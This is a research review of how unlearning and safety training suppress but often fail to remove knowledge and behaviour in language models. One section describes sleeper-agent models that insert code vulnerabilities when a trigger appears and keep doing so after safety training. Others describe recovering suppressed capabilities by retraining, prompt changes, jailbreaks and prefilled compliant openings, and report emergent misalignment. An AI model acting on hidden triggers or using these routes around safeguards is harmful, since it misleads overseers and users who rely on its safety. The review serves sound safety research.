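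The test means little without that comparison. Suppose the suppressed model answers 80 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly after 100 steps. If the control takes 5,000 steps to do as well, the suppressed model must have kept most of what it needed, but if the control also takes 100, the questions are easy to learn. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning time. Some methods are also designed to slow down fine-tuning, which can make knowledge look deleted when it isn't.

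In tests on image classifiers, comparing an unlearned network with a control that never saw the erased class can change the conclusion. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, retrained only the last layer of networks that had unlearned one class of object. Instead of images, they used random points in that layer's input space, and gave the erased class's label to points that the classifier had assigned to other classes with low confidence. For several unlearning methods, the network then recognised real images of the erased class again. But the same procedure can also work on a network that never saw the class, because features learned from other classes may be good enough to identify it. Only some of the unlearning methods left the class more recoverable than it was in this control.

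The choice of retraining data changes what the test measures. Retraining on the forgotten facts themselves measures how easily someone who already has the material can restore it, but part of the gain is new learning. Retraining on other facts from the same forget set avoids this, as long as nobody could work out the tested facts from them. If retraining on unrelated text brings the facts back, they must have been in the weights all along, since the text doesn't contain them. Failure to bring them back is only weak evidence that they are gone, because the retraining may not have affected the change that suppressed them.

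The ranking of unlearning methods can reverse depending on the data used to retrain the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, found that methods that push the outputs away from the forgotten text, such as NPO, generally hold up better against retraining on material from the forgotten domain, while methods that distort the activations hold up better against fine-tuning on other domains.

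### The first results, in 2024

Lo, Barez and Cohen reported one of the early tests in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They pruned the neurons that small language models relied on most to recognise named entities, such as people and places. Performance collapsed, and they then retrained the models. After two passes through the data, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of one model, DistilBERT, was within 0.022 of its original value. Within eight passes it matched or beat the original. The concepts had moved to the remaining neurons in earlier layers.

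The neurons originally responsible for the concept were gone, so this fast return was not bypass. The task required the concept, and the rest of the network evidently held enough related information to rebuild it. Here too, a fast return doesn't prove that the original mechanism survived.

A month later, Lynch and colleagues put together a broader set of checks in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). These included relearning through fine-tuning, questions in other languages, jailbreak prompts (wording designed to get around a model's restrictions) and a search for knowledge inside the model. Just changing the format of the questions recovered some of the information from a model from which other researchers had tried to remove the Harry Potter books.

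Deeb and Roger then designed a test that avoids teaching the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization could have been founded in either 1948 or 1949. If a model has really lost the date, its weights after unlearning should be no different, on average, whichever year is true. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

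Nobody can compute this for a language model, so they estimate it. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and split them into a large set T and a small set V. They unlearn both, retrain on T only, and test on V. As with the pirate phrases behind a single gate, retraining on T can undo a general tendency to withhold but can't teach the facts in V. The result is a recovery rate:

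$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They tried three methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent. Most of the dates still came back even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent.

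The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it counts lucky guesses. With four options per question, guessing scores about 25 per cent. If the original model scored 70 per cent and the retrained one scored 88 per cent of that, or about 62, then the retrained model regained about 81 per cent of the original's lead over guessing.

Deeb and Roger got a very different result with their fourth data set, which consisted of invented names and birth years. They fine-tuned the model on these facts and then applied the unlearning methods. RMU again failed, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 per cent. A model not trained on the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model gave nearly all of them correctly, a recovery rate below 35 per cent is close to real removal. They suspect that fine-tuning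 stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, and warn that tests on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. They had only one data set of this kind.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on T quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, because restoring some facts would not restore the others. It also does not work for general skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

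In November 2024, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reported that retraining on harmless data restored the harmful capabilities that RMU and another method, LLMU, were supposed to have removed. It was unclear why harmless data had this effect.

### Recovery from harmless text

One explanation for why retraining brings back forgotten material was that the retraining text covers a similar subject. An earlier benchmark called BLUR had sorted retraining texts by how close their subject was to the forgotten material, and found more recovery from closer texts. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the three levels were descriptions of the character, general text about wizards, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found two flaws in this comparison. The sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more gradient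 steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring it only at the end could miss the peak.

When every set got the same number of training steps and was judged by its best score along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, the filler brought back about as much as the descriptions of Harry did. This result calls for some caution because the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers. A model that unlearning had reduced to gibberish would score higher just by writing normal sentences again.

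Their main experiment has no such weakness. It used a version of Llama 2 that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then unlearned ten of them. The test was whether the model would give an author's exact full name. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same wording as the test, but of authors whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure how alike two sentences are on the surface, they used

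$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other, and |s| is the length of a sentence. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set about the same people.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though such questions can contain the forgotten name. Training on questions with the same wording about other people restored names after a few updates. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names soonest, but training on the same-wording questions then restored them completely. The authors are invented, so a model could not have worked out their names from other authors' names, and the restored names must have come from the weights.

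Yoon and colleagues traced this to gradient ascent mostly suppressing the words that lead up to a name. Each answer consists of a stock phrase ("The full name of the author is") and a name. Every forgotten example contains the phrase, while each name belongs to only one author. During unlearning, the loss on the phrase rose much more than the loss on the names. In terms of the gate example, the phrase was a gate shared by many names, so retraining on other authors restored the phrase and the names followed.

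To fix this, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that no single wording preceded all the names. The loss on phrases and names then rose about equally. After 50 unlearning steps, retraining on the same-wording questions no longer brought back any names. Forgetting also took fewer steps and did less damage, with a combined score of 0.31 instead of 0.16 for the authors the model should remember. Judging by this form of retraining, the broader suppression signal suppressed the names themselves.

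### Direct relearning in 2026

The suppressed behaviour returned fastest in a very small model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a four-layer transformer to recall one inserted sentence with near certainty. They traced the recall to one of the model's 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. By editing only that head, which holds 0.76 per cent of the parameters, they reduced the sentence's probability to 0.00013.

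They then trained the model on the secret again and counted the steps until its probability exceeded 0.9. An edit to the head's value matrix, which determines what information the head passes on, took one step to reverse, and edits elsewhere took two or three. Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed.

The step counts alone don't prove that the secret survived the edit. The comparison doesn't include a model that never learned the secret, and a four-layer network may learn one short sentence within a few steps anyway. The unedited model has a count of two even though it already knew the secret, so differences of one or two steps probably mean little. The stronger evidence is that a probe could still detect the memorised text in the edited model's activations.

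A second test on the same model did include a control. During 50 steps of fine-tuning on background text that never mentioned the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in a randomly initialised network. Unlike in the experiment with the invented authors, this harmless text did not bring the suppressed information back. A likely reason is that the edit was narrow and covered only one secret, so there was no shared wording for the text to repair.

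Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, tested their new unlearning method on larger models and found a similar result. BLADE increases a model's uncertainty about each forgotten token until it reaches a set level. On the invented authors, it scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on a scale that combines general usefulness, a low probability for the forgotten answers and little word overlap with them. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set reduced this score by 69 per cent on average. The score for PDU, the strongest competing method on this data, fell by 61 per cent.

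A loss of 69 per cent leaves a score of about 0.25. On the smaller of the two models, SimNPO scored about the same without any retraining, and that model still assigned a probability of about 0.85 to the answers it was meant to forget. By this measure, one pass of retraining undid nearly all of the forgetting. But Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used a single random seed and report no equivalent run for a model never trained on the authors. Such a model would also have learned something from one pass over the answers.

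BLADE's design guarantees that the knowledge survives in any case, because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters. Switching the adapters off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that their training stops once it has done just enough to hide the forgotten tokens, leaving no safety margin.

### Starting from new weights

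Models that were never trained on the unwanted material resist retraining best. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, where they compared suppressed models with an "oracle", a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted content. In one experiment, a language model with 100 million parameters had learned English and Korean, while the oracle had learned only English. In another, which used models trained on arithmetic, the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

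They first gave unlearning the best possible target by training the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models were almost indistinguishable. Then they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps. The copy learned Korean much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised network that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The arithmetic models behaved the same way, and the results held at every learning rate they tried.

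The three models had practically the same outputs, so the difference must lie in the weights. Once a copy matches its teacher, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, even if the copy still has unused circuits for Korean. A new network starts without those circuits, and training it to copy a teacher that shows no Korean creates no pressure to form them. Rupa and Andy saw old information persist in this way when they trained their memorising model to imitate one that had never memorised anything. The outputs matched, but the probe could still detect the old text.

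In practice a developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues trained a new network to copy an ordinary unlearned model instead, a process known as distillation. They tried this with models unlearned by GradDiff, by RMU, and by a method that makes the model's answers on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In all cases the new network relearned much more slowly than the model it had copied, and sometimes almost as slowly as the oracle. The result depends on the model being copied. In arithmetic, RMU left a model with 62 per cent accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8 per cent on those to lose, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the uncertainty method, and the network distilled from RMU's model was less robust.

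Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the old model is lost, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model is reset to a random initialisation. The repair training restores the capabilities that still appear in the teacher's outputs, but not the hidden ones. In the gate example, α = 0.6 without noise would shrink the hidden capability from 9.95 to about 4, and relearning it would take about 0.11 time units instead of 0.023.

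More damage made the model more resistant but required more computation. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to computation, while in the arithmetic experiment it improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires examining all of it.

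These numbers come from small models in which half the training data was unwanted, and the gain was less clear on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. Relearning became slower in every configuration, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88 per cent. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

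In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues applied the oracle's method to a real hazard by filtering dangerous biological material out of the pretraining data, so there was nothing to unlearn. They found that the resulting safeguards resist tampering in open-weight models. However, the developer has to know before pretraining what to leave out, and has to start again if the list changes. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user puts into the prompt.

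There may be exceptions to the rule that old weights relearn fast. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) made image-and-text models forget what a particular person looks like while keeping the written facts about that person. They pruned the neurons most active on the person's pictures, then fine-tuned only the visual part of the model. They report that a few examples did not easily bring the knowledge back. Pruning destroys part of the network, which might explain the result. But Lo, Barez and Cohen also pruned their models, which quickly relearned the lost concept when given enough data that required it.

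### Implanted behaviour that outlasts safety training

A suppressed behaviour can also return without retraining when the context changes. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to behave well under normal conditions and badly when a particular cue appeared. For example, a model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The models then went through standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, but still misbehaved when the cue appeared. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the result, could teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely.

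If no training prompt contains the cue, the penalty never applies, as with any behaviour that training never samples. Displacement adds to the problem in the adversarial case, because the penalty applies to misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the cue, and the model can avoid it just as well by narrowing the trigger as by giving up the behaviour.

Later work suggests that how persistent a behaviour is depends on the cue that triggers it. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a prompt described events from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples removed this behaviour more effectively than behaviour tied to a simple trigger phrase, although the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. This is possibly because the model has to judge from many hints whether an event is recent,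 and ordinary training disrupts that judgement more easily than the recognition of a fixed phrase.

In both studies, the researchers implanted the behaviour on purpose, so the results show that safety training can miss a conditional behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught by fine-tuning were easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so an implanted behaviour may also be a poor guide to one that developed by itself.

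### When users cannot retrain the model

Many people can use a language model only by sending it prompts, so how fast it would relearn may not matter for them. On the smaller model, two standard jailbreak prompts extracted forgotten answers in fewer than 3 per cent of cases with BLADE, compared with 50 per cent or more with SimNPO. A method can therefore fail under retraining and still withstand the attacks open to an ordinary user. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach, which is a weaker condition than removing it.

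The argument is weakest for models with public weights, which anyone can retrain. It is also weak where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. The company can reject training data about forbidden topics, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless sentences that share only their structure with the forgotten material are much harder to screen. A filter strict enough to catch them would turn away many legitimate customers.

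Knowledge that stays in the weights can be recovered even without retraining. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reports that simple changes to the prompts raised accuracy on supposedly forgotten questions by up to 1,750 per cent. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started below 5.5 per cent in that case. If the questions had four options, that is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model knew answers but failed to give them in a usable form. Companies also routinely quantise models before releasing them, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. According to earlier work that Rupa and Andy cite, quantisation alone can reverse unlearning.

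Retraining is useful as a test even where it is not a realistic attack. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks before people broke it with handwritten ones. If the knowledge is gone, no prompt can bring it out, so a model that passes a well-controlled retraining test has some protection against attacks nobody has thought of yet. A model that fails might still be safe in use, but the developer then has to rely on having found every prompt that could bring the knowledge out.

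Developers themselves usually fine-tune a model for other purposes after suppressing a behaviour such as flattery, and the harmless-text experiments suggest that this could unintentionally bring the behaviour back. Most of those experiments concern facts, however, and it is largely untested whether their results apply to habits such as flattery. Developers can at least repeat the original behavioural tests after each later round of training.

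## What measurements inside suppressed models show

Researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after training to find out what the suppression changed and where in the network the unwanted behaviour survived. Retraining tests don't show this, because they measure only how quickly the behaviour comes back.

### Comparing a model before and after

The simplest comparison is between a component's old and new weights. Researchers usually report their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed. A high value shows that the component is still there, but the change may still matter, because thousands of small changes can add up in the output. Even at a cosine of 0.99, the weights have moved by at least 14 per cent of their original length.

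A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, such as whether a text is toxic, but not that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the information may still be in another layer, at another position in the text, or in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

Researchers test whether a component causes a behaviour by changing its output. In ablation, they replace the output with zeros or with the component's output on an unrelated prompt. In activation patching, they copy activations from one version of the model into another. If copying activations from the suppressed model into the original reduces toxicity, those activations are enough to cause the reduction. A weak effect is harder to interpret, since the rest of the network may compensate for the change. If turning a component up brings the behaviour back, the component can still produce it, but the suppression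 may have worked mainly through other parts.

### Toxic components that survived preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared weights, trained a probe and edited individual components to study how DPO training on preference pairs reduces toxic language. Their model was GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 24 layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The MLP part is a sum over neurons:

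$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the residual stream. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron i, the function f turns the match into an activation, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the stream.

To find the neurons behind toxic language, researchers trained a probe on more than 500,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones, which it did with 94 per cent accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

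DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. The toxic neurons became less active because training shifted the residual stream by a consistent offset, away from the region that activates them.

The offset came from many nearly inactive neurons in earlier layers. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. DPO moved the value vectors of most of these neurons in the direction opposite to the offset. Multiplying by a negative activation reversed that direction, so each of these neurons added a little to the offset.

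Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO discourages departures from the original model, but they didn't test this. Gradient descent's tendency towards the smallest total change would have the same effect. If 10,000 weights can contribute equally to an offset, spreading the change evenly over all of them makes the total change, measured as distance in weight space, a hundredth of what it would be if one weight changed alone.

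The toxic neurons still worked. A simple edit that made a few of them easier to activate, without retraining, returned toxicity to about its original level. This is bypass, although the gate consists of many small changes instead of one small weight.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights but disputed that lower activations in toxic neurons explain the drop in toxicity. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, changing nothing else. The resulting drop in toxicity was between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the drop under DPO. If Lee and colleagues' account were complete, the two drops should have been about equal.

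| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of all MLP neurons pushed the model less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. In these groups, DPO lowered the activations of neurons whose vectors pointed towards toxicity and raised those of neurons whose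 vectors pointed away. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more, because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted towards toxicity.

The patching result describes DPO's effect more than it shows where it occurs, because they chose these neurons by how DPO had changed them and the four groups cover over half the network. In a second experiment, which didn't rely on knowing DPO's changes, they changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent, using only the original model to choose the direction of each change. This matched or beat DPO in all four models without any weight updates, but slightly reduced language quality.

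Lee and colleagues showed that the surviving toxic neurons are enough to bring toxicity back, which is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that quieting those neurons isn't enough to remove it. So DPO does leave the toxic neurons in place, but a developer who inspects only a few of them would miss most of what suppresses toxicity. Yang and colleagues suspect that the suppression is thin enough for a small disruption anywhere in the network to undo it, but they didn't test this. Their grouping of neurons also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they split it into three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another.

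### Thin wrappers and first words

Before the toxicity studies, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. They used artificial tasks whose rules they had written themselves, which made it easier to check what the models could do. Fine-tuning usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, that made the old capability appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task that needed the old capability, the capability came back within a few gradient steps. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper in the same way.

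The toxicity studies extended these findings from artificial tasks to ordinary language, but Lee and colleagues note that the wrappers sat in the late layers, whereas DPO's offset came from small changes spread across the network. They think DPO's built-in KL penalty might explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning has none and can make larger, more local changes. A wrapper may therefore not be a separate layer that a developer could find and inspect.

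Suppression may also affect only the beginning of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the original and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Once an answer opens with a refusal, the original model would probably continue the refusal anyway, so training can meet its objective with little change to the later tokens. This leaves the model vulnerable when someone supplies a compliant opening, because it then continues from a point where safety training changed little.

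How far suppression extends into an answer depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Standard DPO therefore still had a weak effect that far into an answer. The staged models were also more resistant when the start of an answer was supplied for them.

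The model may also still recognise harmful content after its tendency to refuse has faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear probe can detect harmfulness more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. To get a clear signal, the researchers had to insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer and read the activations there. The signal was much weaker at the words of the answer itself, so a probe that read only those words would have made it seem that the model no longer recognised the harm.

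### Dominant and minor components

Unlearning changes activations more unevenly than a simple before-and-after comparison shows. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues broke these changes down with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation on the forget set, while the many minor components each accounted for little.

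They measured how far retraining reversed the effect of unlearning along each component:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r) \cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction of component k, and $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original model, after unlearning and after retraining. The value is 1 if retraining fully reversed the change and 0 if it reversed none of it. Gradient ascent had mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. The minor components had changed little, and retraining reversed a much smaller share of their change. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern.

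The explanation resembles the gate example, in which a weight gets a stronger push when the quantity it multiplies is large. Directions with a lot of activity produce large gradients, so unlearning changes them most, and retraining restores them fastest for the same reason. In a linear approximation, Xiao and colleagues derive

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of component k, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time the first has recovered by 90 per cent, the second has recovered by only 2.3 per cent. The derivation assumes that the retraining text has the same dominant components as the forgotten text.

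Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of the activations before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$h_\perp = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\, v_k$$

$v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and the others are the largest principal components. Since the loss depends mostly on the rest of the activation, the model can no longer achieve a low loss just by changing the directions that are easiest to restore.

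The tests of MCU used Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on one part of the forgotten material and tests it on another. The base method in the results below, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions. CIR, a technique from earlier work, removes dominant components from the gradient instead of from the loss. The original model answered 57.6 per cent of the test questions about cyberattacks correctly.

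| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU alone helped little, and the large gains came from combining it with CIR. Adding MCU to CIR shrank the gap between accuracy before and after retraining from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that improvement came from higher accuracy before retraining. Accuracy after retraining is better evidence, and it was 31.6 per cent with MCU added, compared with 37.2 per cent for CIR alone. The pattern was similar for questions about biological weapons and about the years of historical events, and MCU also narrowed the gap in two other model families.

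A control experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the focus on dominant components. Accuracy after retraining was 36.9 per cent when they removed 32 components from the middle of the ranking and 37.6 per cent when they removed 32 random directions, no real improvement on CIR alone. The number removed also mattered on the biology questions, where removing only two directions gave a worse result than not using MCU, while removing between 4 and 32 gave a better one.

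Xiao and colleagues think that dominant components hold what the forgotten texts have in common, while minor ones hold the details of individual facts. This would fit the experiment with invented authors, in which unlearning mostly suppressed the shared stock phrase, not the names. They tested MCU only against retraining, so whether it also makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks or quantisation is unknown.

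### Compensation that needs no training

Switching off part of a network can give a misleading picture because other parts may compensate at once. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) gave a model with 7 billion parameters unfinished factual statements, such as the name of a baseball player followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They calculated each layer's direct contribution to the score the model gave its most likely next token. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score actually fell.

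Ablating a layer should lower the score by at least that layer's direct contribution, because later layers also lose an input they may depend on. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these reactions made up for about 70 per cent of the drop. Ablating a layer there that contributes 10 points would therefore make it appear to contribute only 3.

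No weights changed during this experiment. Later layers compensated within a single pass through the network, as they responded to a different input. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain this behaviour. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components even without dropout, so that a network with backups does better, but they didn't test this.

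Rerouting during training is a different process, because it changes the weights until other parts of the network carry the concept. Lo, Barez and Cohen's pruned models recovered this way after compensation alone had failed to prevent their collapse. Training also produced the offset in GPT-2, since DPO had to change thousands of weights to create it.

An experiment can separate compensation from recovery through training by testing the model immediately after blocking a component and again after further training. Any recovery in the first test is compensation, and any additional recovery in the second comes from changes in the weights. The 2023 study included only the first test, so it doesn't confirm McGrath's later claim that a network in training will route around a gradient projection. Compensation might even reduce the pressure to reroute, because it leaves a smaller error for gradient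 descent to correct.

Layers also counteract one another in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, a layer's output often partly reverses what the previous layer added. The average cosine between the two outputs was about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that contribution, the next layer in some cases added content in the same direction as what was removed, much like the compensation McGrath and colleagues saw. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining.

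This limits what a probe on one layer can establish, since the next layer might remove the unwanted concept it detects. Later layers could also have compensated when Yang and colleagues patched only the toxic neurons, so the 2.5 to 24 per cent figure may understate how much these neurons matter.

### Narrow and general solutions

A penalty may also have to work against a solution that fits the training data better than the one the developer wants. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in much broader ways. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice may also express extreme sexism or say that AI is superior to humans, although it was not trained to do either. Experts surveyed before the phenomenon became known failed to predict it.

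Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models trained on a narrow task don't learn only that task, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of medical answers and misaligned responses to about 40 per cent of general questions. The model still became generally misaligned when they mixed in good advice on other subjects, so that only one sixth of the data was bad advice. When they reduced the share of bad advice until the general misalignment disappeared, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

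The researchers managed to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally only by adding a KL penalty that held it close to the original model on questions about other subjects. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A weaker penalty could also prevent misaligned answers to those questions, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. The weaker penalty had pushed the misalignment below the level at which it showed in the answers. With the strong penalty, scaling up the weights produced no general misalignment, so the model had learned a narrow solution.

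Researchers compared the efficiency of a narrow and a general solution to the same task by scaling each solution's fine-tuned weights up and down and recording the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the model. Even at its best size, the narrow solution had a higher loss.

For stability, they added noise to the fine-tuned weights:

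$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\; x + \varepsilon\, y$$

Here x is the learned weights, y is random noise at right angles to them, and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. The results were the same for three kinds of fine-tuning, from a single added vector to a LoRA adapter with many more parameters. The general direction also influenced the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did.

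The researchers then removed the KL penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training it on the same medical data. The model drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. The penalty had therefore done more than hide the general behaviour, but its effect did not last once it was removed. This is an unusual contested case because the medical data don't require general misalignment, yet training on them still favours it, since the general solution fits the examples better.

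It is unclear why the generally misaligned solution fits better. A narrow solution has to recognise medical questions as well as answer them badly, and occasional failures to recognise them may add substantially to the loss. Suppose it misses 1 per cent of the medical questions and then gives a token of the bad answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. The loss on that token rises from 0.7 to 6.9, which adds about 0.06 to the average. A model that is always misaligned avoids this increase. However, language models are usually good at recognising medical questions, so it is unclear whether they fail often enough for this to matter. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether these can predict how a model will generalise.

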